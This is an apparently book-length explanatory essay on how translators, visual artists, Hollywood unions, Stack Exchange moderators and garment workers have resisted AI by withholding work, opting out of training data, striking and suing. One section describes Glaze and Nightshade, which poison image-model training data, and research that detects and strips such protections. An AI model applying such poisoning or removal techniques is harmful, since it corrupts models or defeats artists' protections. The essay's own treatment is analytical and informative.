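In late 2025 Harlequin, a publisher of inexpensive romance novels, gave French translators a real choice about whether to correct machine translations. ATLF (2025), the French association of literary translators, reported in a joint statement with En chair et en os that the publisher had telephoned several dozen regular translators to say their current contracts would be their last. A communications agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the result. The dismissed translators could apply for this work at lower pay, with no guarantee of getting it, and many refused.

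The statement's supporters included CEATL, the French subtitlers, publishers and booksellers. HarperCollins France, which owns the imprint, told Publishers Weekly that it was "conducting tests" with experienced translators who used AI for part of the work (*Harlequin France to Test AI Translation*, 2026). In February it went ahead with one series, Harlequin Azur. The company argued that falling sales made this necessary to keep the price of a book at €4.99 (Publishers Weekly, *In Europe’s Translation Markets, English Dominates, Japanese Grows, AI Disrupts*).

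The translators could refuse the new job, but their old one had already ended, so they had no work left to withhold. Some had worked for Harlequin for twenty years, but as authors they were not entitled to notice or unemployment benefits. A strike before the telephone calls might have hurt the publisher by interrupting translations it still needed.

### Mozilla's Japanese volunteers

Volunteers can refuse without losing income. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, has long relied on volunteers to translate its help pages. On October 22, 2025, it introduced a bot that translated pages into Japanese and published each update after 72 hours if nobody had reviewed it. The bot replaced more than 300 articles. The leader of the Japanese group, who uses the name marsf and had contributed for over 20 years, complained that the bot ignored the group's guidelines and left no time to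 train newcomers.

On November 4 marsf resigned and declared the Japanese community closed, though members could continue individually. In the announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Japanese Mozilla volunteer translation team disbands as AI translation destroyed their work*, marsf forbade Mozilla to train AI on marsf's own translations and asked it to remove them from any data already used. Linuxiac, in *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community*, and other technology sites reported the departure, which brought Mozilla a lot of bad publicity.

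In *Community call* (kelimutu, 2025), a forum discussion around a meeting that month, other volunteers asked Mozilla to turn off the bot for languages with active teams, but Mozilla kept it and offered no opt-out. The only person maintaining the Italian pages said he had trained two recruits who lost interest once the bot began updating articles within seconds. The bot had also deleted a link he had added to explain the word "tenant".

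Mozilla did give volunteers more time. Its *Understanding Machine Translation automated review process* sets the review period at seven days and specifies an AI label for pages that nobody has checked. One volunteer had proposed giving people the first seven days to translate an article and using the bot only if they didn't, but the bot still goes first. The departure may have helped win the longer deadline, though volunteers elsewhere were also complaining.

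The Japanese group may have had no training feedback to withhold. In the same discussion, a volunteer wished that the machine translation would learn from corrections so that people wouldn't have to keep fixing the same mistakes. If the bot wasn't learning from corrections, Mozilla lost reviewers but no training data when the volunteers left. Mozilla had already decided that it could publish pages without a review.

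### Jobs and pay

Machine translation was reducing translators' work well before chatbots. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared areas of the United States with different levels of Google Translate use after its mobile app came out. They found that translator employment suffered where use was higher, and estimated that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs.

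The job market can still look healthy, because a profession can grow and have 28,000 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) asked why translators still had so much work. Such losses are difficult to organize against because the people who would have filled those jobs don't know it.

Yamada cites a 2024 Society of Authors survey in which more than a third of literary translators in Britain said they had lost work because of generative AI, and more than 40% said they had lost income. Translators with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

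Pay per word also doesn't reflect how long the work takes. Someone who translates 400 words an hour at €0.09 a word earns €36 an hour. A post-editor paid half as much per word would earn €18 at that speed, and would have to correct 800 words an hour to earn the same €36. Pintat, whose income has halved, says that corrections often take longer than translating from scratch.

Translators lose more income by refusing this work now that there is so much of it. Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* cites a 2024 industry report that found post-editing was already the dominant way to produce translations. Pintat says it makes up 95% of his work, so a boycott would cost him nearly everything he earns.

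### Why the refusals have had little effect

Agencies already have a large stock of translations, and a refusal reduces only the number of new ones. Suppose an agency holds 100 million translated sentences and expects 5 million more next year. If a fifth of its translators stop work, it ends the year with 104 million instead of 105 million. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, its software's reducible error would be 0.3% higher than without the refusal, or 1.5% higher if all the translators stopped. The loss would sooner affect how well the software translates new vocabulary, such as the names of a product's latest features, which older translations don't contain.

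Translators' strongest threat is to withhold the finished translation, as in an ordinary strike, because failing to deliver a client's manual on time is a more urgent problem for an agency than slightly worse software. But translators work alone for many agencies and seldom know who else has received the same offer, so one who refuses a job loses it to someone who accepts it.

Some translators don't think they should act together. Moorkens and Lewis report that some survey respondents wanted the market to set prices, while others believed that competition law forbids freelancers from fixing theirs. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines have since made joint negotiation legally safer for many freelancers. Precedents include an agreement between Italian literary translators and publishers, and a collective bargaining agreement for translators in Washington State's Medicaid health program.

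Many translators keep copies of their translation memories, which Moorkens and Lewis suggest they could pool and license to developers. The money would go to the community as a whole, since nobody can trace one translator's contribution through a trained system. But clients also have copies and often own the rights. The pool would have to be better organized or more current than what developers can buy elsewhere.

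Some buyers will also accept a worse translation. Mac Eoghain heard from a Spanish translator that the European Commission had replaced many of her colleagues with its own software. The Commission warns on its website that such translations give only "a basic idea of the content" and that it accepts no liability for errors. A buyer that needs only the gist may lose almost nothing by using a poor translation.

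### Rare languages, literature and specialist texts

Translators of rare languages have the best bargaining position. Irish became a full working language of the European Union in 2022, which created a large legal demand for translations and left agencies short of translators. Mac Eoghain usually gets his full rate when he refuses to lower it, because project managers can't easily find anyone else. Amazon's translation tool for self-published books, introduced in November 2025, covers only translation between English and Spanish and from German to English. According to a market report summarized in Publishers Weekly, this limited coverage is partly due to a lack of training data for smaller languages.

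Irish translators may not keep their leverage. Mac Eoghain finds machine translation between Irish and English "alarmingly accurate", which he attributes to the large body of European and Irish legislation that exists in both languages. German-to-Irish software is still poor. Public demand for Irish translation gives translators leverage, but it also produces the data that erodes it. A translator who held back to preserve the shortage would also harm the language.

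Literary translators have a different advantage, because a poor translation can spoil the book and they often retain more rights than commercial translators do. This gives CEATL's opt-in clause some force, at least with publishers that still commission human translators. The Harlequin case shows that this advantage does little to protect translators at the cheaper end of the market, where a publisher may value a low cover price more than good writing.

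Specialist knowledge has protected translators' workload better than their pay. Translators interviewed in Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* say they no longer get simple texts but still get complex and sensitive ones. According to the article, machine errors now read so naturally that only an expert notices them. That ought to make experts more valuable, but agencies now pay Pintat, who specialized in medical technology and pharmaceuticals, to clean up AI output. Clients who can't see the errors may not understand why removing them should cost as much as translating the text.

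## Artists who try to keep their work out of training sets

A translator can keep her corrections from an agency by turning down a post-editing job, but an illustrator has a harder time keeping her work from AI developers because most of her pictures are already online. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. A rubric that a doctor hasn't written yet is fully excludable, while a painting on a public web page is barely so, because anyone who can see it can copy it.

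An illustrator could stop posting her work online, but then clients wouldn't find her. Studios hire people for films and games from ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital art, according to the culture site The Mary Sue. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, writes that games and animation companies also look for staff on DeviantArt, an older site, and that art students use it to build portfolios for school applications.

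Artists have a motive to keep their work out of training sets. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). They found that 99% disliked generative AI and about 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. The survey probably overstates the hostility, since it spread largely through artists' own networks and people with strong views were more likely to answer. Only 12% of respondents belonged to a labor organization, although 38% worked in an industry that had one.

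Artists police one another's use of AI. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using it. This discourages illustrators from using image generators, but it doesn't affect what developers train the generators on.

### Protests at DeviantArt and ArtStation

In November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion, and by default made all the art on its site available for AI training. Artists wanted their work excluded unless they agreed to its use. Many closed their accounts or stopped posting, though nobody seems to have counted them. According to Lin, DeviantArt changed the default after two days, while Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists* reports that the company rewrote its terms within hours.

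The artists had won their main demand almost at once, but DeviantArt gave up little. Stable Diffusion had been public since August, and the new default could not remove anything the model had already learned. For future models, the setting only signaled to outside developers that an artist objected. DeviantArt also kept DreamUp. In April 2026 the company boasted that it had been "100% right" to embrace generative AI, according to Tubefilter's *deviantART says artists made $23 million on its platform last year* (2026).

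In December, artists led by the illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes uploaded anti-AI badges to their ArtStation portfolios until the badges filled the site's front page. They wanted ArtStation to remove AI-generated pictures. The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* put the number of participants in the hundreds, while 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest* put it in the thousands. ArtStation claimed more than three million users, so even 3,000 protesters would have been only about one in a thousand.

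Epic Games, which owns ArtStation, refused to ban AI pictures. On December 16 the site introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to forbid training on a picture. The tag was off by default, and artists had to apply it to each picture individually, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). ArtStation also hid or removed protest images, saying they broke its terms of service, according to Carter's *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (2022).

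Some users deleted their accounts, but most protesters didn't withhold any work. They uploaded extra pictures, which embarrassed ArtStation without threatening its supply of art. Paying customers had more success that winter, when the makers of Clip Studio Paint, a Japanese drawing program, announced an image generator and dropped it within days because artists who used the program complained.

### Opt-out registries

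A tag on one site doesn't cover copies of a picture elsewhere, so some artists wanted a central list. In September 2022, Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon founded Spawning, which let artists search the data used to train Stable Diffusion for their own work and mark it as off limits. That December, Stability AI promised to respect these requests when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. American law did not require its competitors to do the same.

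By the deadline in March 2023, Spawning had collected opt-outs for 80 million works. Partnerships with sites such as ArtStation and Shutterstock let it collect many more than artists could easily have entered by hand. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts this at only about 3% of a dataset of more than two billion images. If the missing images were typical of the rest, removing them would raise the reducible error by 0.9%, assuming a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3. But professional artists are more likely than other people to opt out, so the images were probably not typical, and the model could have lost more than this average in some styles of illustration.

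The promise also didn't cover earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which people had already downloaded. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* argues that opt-outs leave artists to do work that developers created. An artist has to learn that the list exists, find each picture and repeat the process for any developer that keeps its own list.

Even a developer willing to honor opt-outs may miss one. LAION-5B is a list of links to images. Spawning explains in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that the list doesn't record which page a link came from, so information about the owner gets lost. An artist who opts out a picture on her own site may also overlook a fan's copy on another.

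Opt-out requests sent to one organization can also fail to reach others that use its data. LAION found its links in the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages a month. Common Crawl had been receiving opt-out requests, but many people who used its archive didn't know about them. It began publishing the requests in September 2025.

### The move to Cara

In 2024 artists tried moving to Cara, a portfolio site founded by the photographer Jingna Zhang, after Meta announced that it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta gave American users no way to opt out. Cara bars AI-generated pictures from portfolios and tags members' uploads "NoAI" by default. It grew from roughly 40,000 users to 650,000 in about a week around the beginning of June.

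The newcomers made no joint demand of Meta and could still post on Instagram, where most of their audience remained. If all of them had left, Instagram would have lost well under 0.1% of its users, though a larger share of its professional artists. Meta kept its plan in the United States. In the European Union, it paused the plan that June at the request of the Irish data protection regulator and resumed it the following year.

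Cara can promise not to train AI on its members' work, but it can't promise that other companies won't. Members' pictures have to be visible to attract clients, and the tag is only a request that those companies' crawlers not collect them.

### Did artists publish less?

Lin measured how DeviantArt's artists responded to DreamUp by comparing 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists from January 2021 to December 2023. An image generator can easily imitate the digital artists' work. The craft artists make things like jewelry, dolls and woodwork and post photographs of them. DeviantArt had featured work by every artist in both groups before 2021, and none of the artists had labeled any of their work as AI-generated.

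After the launch, digital artists published 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. (An earlier version of the paper gave 22%.) The estimate comes from a model of percentage changes, in which the effect of the launch is −0.24 on a logarithmic scale:

e^(−0.24) − 1 = −21%

The size of the effect is uncertain. An ordinary linear regression gives a decline of 12%, which could be due to chance, and capping the most extreme monthly counts reduces the main estimate to 14%. The craft artists also published slightly more after the launch, which widens the gap between the groups. But Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch, when the angriest artists may already have deleted their accounts. They would be missing from the sample, so the true decline could be larger.

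About 1,500 of the artists also had professional Instagram accounts, where the digital artists' posting did not change significantly. Like the photographers at Unsplash, they seem to have turned away from one site without giving up their art. This can't have protected them much, since a developer could copy the pictures from Instagram instead. The works they posted on both sites continued to get more likes on Instagram than the works they posted only on Instagram, by about the same margin as before, so they weren't keeping their best pictures off DeviantArt.

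A decline of this size would barely affect a developer with a copy of the archive. DeviantArt had accumulated more than 550 million works by June 2023, an average of about 24 million a year since 2000. If everyone on the site had cut back by 21%, DeviantArt would have received about five million fewer works a year, less than 1% of what it already had. Meanwhile, about 11% of the artists in Lin's sample had started using AI, and those who had been on the site before DreamUp increased their output by 55% to 60%.

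### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI-generated art within two weeks of each other in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned it in February, and Lofter opened an image generator in March. Lofter's artists suspected that the generator had been trained on their work. The company denied this, but withdrew the tool within days and apologized twice. Some of the response was organized. According to KrASIA's *China finds itself in copyright storm*, the illustrator Gao Yue deleted her account after other creators called on people to delete theirs.

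*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that creators became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom. The Marketing Science Institute's summary of the study, *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), puts the decline at more than 15%, lasting at least six months. The increase at Graffiti Kingdom faded after about two months. An early version of the study put Lofter's decline at 40% to 50%, so the direction of the change there is more certain than its size.

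The researchers compared creators who had been on a site for the same length of time, some before the policy changed and some after. Any general change in the spring of 2023, when image generators were improving quickly, could therefore look like an effect of Lofter's launch. The increase at Graffiti Kingdom at about the same time is evidence that a general change was not the cause.

The most popular creators on Lofter cut back more than others, whereas Lin found no clear difference between better and worse artists on DeviantArt. Losing uploads from popular artists hurts a site more than losing the same number from others. The effect on a model is less clear, because popular art isn't necessarily the most useful for training.

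### Protest or discouragement

An artist may post less because she objects to AI training or because she no longer expects to find an audience. Both reduce uploads, but a company that gives in to protesters' demands can win back only the artists who were protesting.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of the Japanese site Pixiv, found evidence of discouragement. After a well-known image generator came out, illustrators who didn't rely on AI posted much less, while comic artists cut back less. Comics were harder to generate because their pictures need to match from panel to panel. Comic artists had just as much reason to object to training, so the difference suggests that competition mattered. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks after the generator's launch.

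The decline on DeviantArt looks more like a protest. Lin found no sign that AI pictures were drawing attention away from other artists there, and the decline didn't extend to Instagram. Motives at Lofter were mixed. About 7% of the complaints were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about replacement, poor quality and copyright. Fear of replacement could lead to either response.

On both DeviantArt and Lofter, artists continued to post less for months after the company backed down. This weakens their position if they want to bargain. A union can promise that its members will return to work once the employer signs, but thousands of artists acting separately can't promise to start posting again. A company that has already angered them therefore has less reason to make further concessions. Other sites might still learn from the example and avoid the same mistake.

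### Tools that alter the pictures

Some artists keep posting their pictures but try to make them less useful for training. The best-known tools for this come from the lab of Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Zhao attended a town hall where artists were discussing AI and offered to build something that would turn their art into "digital junk" when someone added it to a dataset.

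His group's tool Glaze makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that cause a model to detect a different style. Nightshade, from the same group, is a form of data poisoning meant to teach the model false associations. The University of Cambridge reports that people have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

Glaze is better suited to stopping an individual imitator than a large developer. Someone who adapts an existing model to copy one illustrator may use a few dozen of her pictures, so if she has altered all of them, she has altered the whole training set. In a dataset of two billion images, her pictures would make almost no difference unless a great many other artists altered theirs too.

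The protection also doesn't last reliably. In 2025 Hanna Foerster of Cambridge and colleagues presented LightShed, a method that detected pictures altered with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and removed the alterations. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze has a similar weakness, because its changes follow patterns that recur from one picture to the next.

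Removing protection has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, tested ordinary image models against six kinds of protection, including one that guards against imitation of an artist's style. The models removed a wide range of protections and outperformed methods designed for that purpose. More capable models removed protection more effectively, and the researchers tried and failed to design a form that resisted removal. According to *PREEMPT* (2026), whether protection survives also depends on how people edit a picture after its release.

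Developers gain an advantage as time passes. As Pleimling and colleagues point out, an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, because she can't recall the copies once someone learns to remove the protection. A developer can store protected pictures until a better removal method is available.

Detecting altered pictures could also help artists who want to be left out of training sets, if the developer discards every picture it detects. But a developer can also use the same detector to find pictures and remove their alterations, and artists have no way of knowing how it is used.

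### The lawsuit against Stability AI

Courts could give artists the power to keep their work out of training sets, something tags and altered pictures have not done. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California, and they later added Runway as a defendant. The case was the first copyright lawsuit against generative AI companies over art, and it has moved slowly.

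In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed. The artists argue, among other things, that an image generator is itself an unlawful copy because it contains their pictures in some form. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, the judge found this plausible but left open whether the generator does contain the pictures. The High Court in London has rejected a similar argument in Getty's case.

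Orrick has now scheduled a hearing for September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the hearing will cover whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether the judge can decide it without a trial. There is no trial date.

Class certification would matter for collective action because it would let a few named artists represent everyone in the same position. Free riders wouldn't weaken the case, whereas an ordinary boycott depends on each artist choosing to take part. The artists could win damages for past training, or an order restricting what the companies do next, which could affect future models.

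Authors have so far found it easier to get money than control over whether AI developers train on their books. In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that the company's use of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the judge gave final approval in July 2026. Under the fair use ruling, a developer can still buy a book and train on it against the author's wishes. A different judge found that Meta's training on books without consent was also fair use, and in June 2026 the authors in that case asked for permission to appeal.

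European artists have a stronger right to exclude their work because EU law lets them opt out of data mining. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* explains that academic research institutions can ignore the opt-out. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied a research exception to LAION, which the photographer Robert Kneschke had sued for copying one of his pictures. Companies had used LAION's dataset to train commercial models, so the research exception can undo much of the opt-out's protection.

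An American victory or a European opt-out might not stop a generator from imitating an artist's style, because copyright protects particular works. In March 2025, ChatGPT users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. After a public debate about copyright, OpenAI said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. The artists had no clear legal right to this restriction and had not withheld any pictures to get it. The restriction doesn't remove anyone's work from the training data.

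## Stoppages by writers, performers, site moderators and factory workers

The artists who tried to keep their pictures out of training sets mostly acted alone or in loose groups. Hollywood's writers and actors, by contrast, have unions that bargain for nearly everyone who writes or performs for the major studios. Both unions struck in 2023, partly over AI. The volunteer moderators of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, stopped work that summer. In 2026, garment workers near Delhi resisted wearing cameras that recorded their hands to train robots.

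### Hollywood in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck on May 2, 2023, and its 11,500 members stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed in July and ended its strike on November 9, after 118 days. The overlapping strikes shut the industry down for 191 days in all, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Both unions were negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services.

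At first the writers' strike saved the studios money. Warner Bros. Discovery told investors that lower spending had added roughly $100 million to its cash flow in the spring quarter. By September it expected the two strikes to cut its earnings for the year by $300 million to $500 million. The studios had a stock of finished films, as the record companies had old recordings in 1942. But they couldn't make many new films, and striking actors refused to publicize the finished ones.

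The writers mainly wanted better pay from streaming, but they also demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not treat its output as source material, and not train it on members' scripts. A writer who adapts source material, such as a novel or article, may get less credit and money. According to the guild, the studios rejected these demands before the strike and offered an annual meeting about new technology.

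The strike won the first two demands. According to the WGA's summary of the 2023 contract, a studio also can't require a writer to use software such as ChatGPT and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. This removes much of the financial reason for generating a first draft with AI.

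The writers did not get a ban on training. The Authors Guild, which represents book authors, reports that each side reserved its rights because the law was unsettled. The WGA and the studios can still dispute whether studios may let anyone train AI on WGA members' scripts. The studios probably gave up little by granting the first two demands, since no model in 2023 could write a good film script by itself. They had more reason to keep the right to license scripts for training, which might have become valuable.

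The actors worried about digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans indefinitely. The studios denied making this proposal. The contract that ended the strike requires consent and payment for most uses of a replica. According to DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023), 78% of the members who voted approved the contract, and the union valued it at more than a billion dollars in new wages and benefit funding.

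Hollywood's directors also obtained AI protections in 2023, without striking. In June, their union, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), reached an agreement that bars studios from using generative AI to do members' work. The writers had already been on strike for a month, and the studios had good reason to avoid a second strike. The directors may therefore have benefited from a strike for which the writers were giving up income.

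### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's members struck again on July 26, 2024, this time against ten video game companies, including Activision and Electronic Arts. The companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, and the remaining dispute was about AI.

Part of that dispute concerned performers who supply only movement. They wear sensors while they run, fall or fight, and the company transfers the recorded motion to a game character. SAG-AFTRA said the companies wanted to treat some of these recordings as mere data, so that a performer whom players couldn't recognize would have no say over AI uses. Recorded movement is a demonstration, just as a doctor's model answer is.

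This strike put less pressure on employers than the Hollywood strike. An older clause let work continue on many games already in production, and many games don't use union performers. Some games came out with silent characters in their English versions, but the Chinese company HoYoverse recast two English-language roles in *Zenless Zone Zero* after the actors declined to work without union protection against AI. The union also let members work on more than a hundred games whose makers accepted its AI terms early. This kept some members employed and gave those makers an advantage over the struck companies.

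The strike lasted almost 11 months, until June 11, 2025. Members then approved a contract that raised pay by about 15% immediately and requires consent and disclosure when a company uses AI to make a replica. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so companies can't use their replicas to generate new lines.

### What the 2026 contracts require

The Hollywood contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and all three unions settled without a strike. The WGA (2026) agreement with the studios has one new paragraph on AI training. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. The discussion can include "remuneration, if any". As early reports said, the agreement requires notice but not payment. It also gives writers no right to refuse and doesn't say how soon the notice must arrive.

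The duty to notify applies only if the studio receives compensation and the licence goes to an unaffiliated company that wants to train a public, commercial system to create new material. Many other uses fall outside it:

| What happens to a script | Must the studio notify the guild under this clause? |
|---|---|
| The studio sells a training licence to the maker of a public chatbot | Yes |
| The studio licenses the script to an affiliated company | No |
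| The studio trains a private model for its own use | No |
| A developer copies the script without a licence | No |

A separate clause requires studios to meet the guild twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use AI in film and television production. The guild could learn about a private model at these meetings, though confidentiality agreements may restrict what it can tell its members.

The trade publication RedShark News suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms in return for money for their health plan. The plan was in serious trouble, and the WGA estimates that the agreement will bring it at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. The studios refused to share revenue from public AI models with any of the unions. According to TheWrap, the studios said that licensing to AI companies was not yet a real source of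 income and that they didn't want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year, when OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora.

If the studios were right about the income, the writers lost little by accepting a promise of notice instead of a fee. They would lose more if licensing became profitable before the contract expires in May 2030. If the studios disclosed the terms, the writers could then at least use the notices to work out how much to ask for.

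The actors' clause on training licences is almost the same as the writers', according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The actors got much more on replicas. The 2023 contract let a studio use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking, but the new one requires consent for films and shows that start shooting in July 2027 or later. Studios also promised not to cast a "synthetic", an invented AI performer, in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". If a studio breaks that promise, the union can seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned.

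The actors' contract also bars a studio from using a performer's replica during a strike if the replica requires the performer's consent and the performer could lawfully refuse to work. A replica, like an old rubric, lets past work replace new work. No agreement stops an AI developer from using a striking doctor's old rubric, but the actors' clause is a model for such an agreement.

The directors gained employer-funded training in AI and control over any AI-generated footage in their productions. The Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios* reports that studios must tell the guild when they license a director's work for AI training. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* adds that the studios agreed to bargain over any compensation, and calls this consistent with the writers' and actors' terms. The writers' agreement, however, obliges a studio only to meet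 and discuss, which is weaker than a duty to bargain.

More than 90% of the actors who voted approved their contract, though only about 19% of those eligible took part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their minimum pay will rise by 3% a year. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the contract that followed the 2023 strike raised it by 7%, 4% and 3.5%. Inflation had been higher before the earlier contract, so the difference in raises doesn't measure the strike's effect. The memory of 2023 may also have helped the unions in 2026, because the studios wanted four years of labor peace and agreed to record health contributions to get it.

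### Studios as intermediaries

The Hollywood unions bargain with studios, which own the scripts and films, so a writer who objects to an AI developer's use of a script usually depends on a studio to act. In November 2024, The Atlantic reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had trained models on a dataset with subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The following month, the WGA wrote to the studios, complaining that they had done nothing to stop this and urging them to sue.

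Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an AI image generator company, in June 2025, accusing it of copying characters such as Darth Vader. Those characters are valuable studio property, so the studios had their own reasons to sue. A studio's interests differ from its writers' when an AI developer offers to pay, because the studio can keep the whole fee.

The contracts also apply only to work for studios, so they don't stop a screenwriter from taking a job grading a chatbot's dialogue, as some have done when film work was scarce. A union that wanted its members to withhold such expert feedback would need a separate agreement among them, and probably a separate legal defence.

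### The Stack Exchange moderators' strike

Programmers have long asked questions about code on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's best-known site. Elected volunteers, rather than company staff, do most of the moderation. They remove spam, settle disputes and suspend people who break the rules. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, because many looked convincing but were wrong.

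At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators to stop, in most cases, removing answers just because they appeared to be AI-generated. It argued that detection was unreliable and that moderators were suspending innocent people. Moderators objected that their private instructions were stricter than the published version, and that false answers would accumulate. Many of them stopped work on June 5. Volunteers also switched off a program that detected spam across the network.

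The company said 11% of its moderators took part, but it needed their work every day, because spam and bad answers pile up as soon as people stop removing them. The strikers were volunteers, so they lost no wages, and experienced replacements willing to work unpaid would have been hard to find. The company could have removed the strikers as moderators, but that would have made the shortage permanent.

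The strikers also objected when they learned that the company had quietly stopped its regular public releases of the site's questions and answers. Anyone could download these releases, which AI developers had used as training data. The company's chief executive had said in April that AI developers should pay for the data. In this case the company was withholding data, and the moderators wanted it kept open for researchers and for anyone who might need to rebuild the site elsewhere.

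The company resumed the releases in June, and the strike ended in early August with a negotiated settlement. Moderators could again remove suspected AI answers that showed certain agreed signs of machine writing. The company also committed to keeping the data available and consulting moderators before changing their rules. In July 2024 it moved the releases to its own site, where people have to log in and accept that the files are not for training large language models.

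The moderators won a say in the standard Stack Overflow uses to judge answers. This could affect AI training indirectly, since developers who use the site's posts get fewer machine-written mistakes if moderators remove them. The moderators gained no influence over how developers use the posts.

### Deleted answers and disappearing questions

In May 2024, Stack Overflow announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its posts. Some users tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages. One of them, Ben Humphreys, reported that moderators restored his most popular answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. The site's rules don't let people remove useful answers at will, and its Creative Commons licence lets others keep using a post after its author changes their mind.

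A year earlier, the moderators had power because the site needed their ongoing work. The users who deleted answers tried to take back work that the site, OpenAI and anyone with an old data release already had. Refusing to write new answers would have been harder to reverse, but no organized group of contributors did so on a scale that anyone has measured.

New contributions nevertheless collapsed. Programmers asked around 200,000 questions a month at Stack Overflow's peak, but only about 4,000 in December 2025. Fewer questions also mean fewer answers for AI developers to train on. An enormous data strike could cause such a drop, but these totals alone don't show that one did.

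Most of the decline probably had nothing to do with protest. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT helped little. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 25% within six months of its release. Those six months ended before the moderators' strike and a year before the OpenAI deal.

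The drop was also larger for widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT handled best. People who wanted a quick answer would have kept asking about obscure languages on the site, but protesters would have had no particular reason to treat those languages differently. The number of questions had already been declining before ChatGPT, and some users had long complained of an unfriendly reception.

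When a programmer asks ChatGPT a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow, OpenAI still receives the question and often learns whether the suggested code worked, while competitors and the public receive nothing. The collapse of Stack Overflow moved some training data from a public site to private companies without reducing what the largest of them could collect.

### Indian tailors and the head cameras

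Robot developers want recordings of skilled hands at work because sewing and packing are hard to describe in words, and simulations model cloth poorly. In early 2026 the startup Egolab.AI supplied head-mounted cameras to two garment factories near Delhi. *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) describes tailors who pried the cameras open, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and conversations.

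Managers had given the workers other explanations for the cameras, such as attracting customers or training future workers. The workers received a carton of mango drink for wearing them. According to The Wire, which published the full report, the report draws on interviews with 20 workers at Pearl Apparel, which employs 500 to 600 people, and Pearl Global, a multinational that supplies Zara and Gap.

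The workers asked to take the cameras off, and when supervisors refused, many stopped wearing them or repeatedly removed them to spoil the footage. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift. Because the workers were still sewing, they kept their wages while withholding the recordings, much like people who keep using an AI system but stop correcting it.

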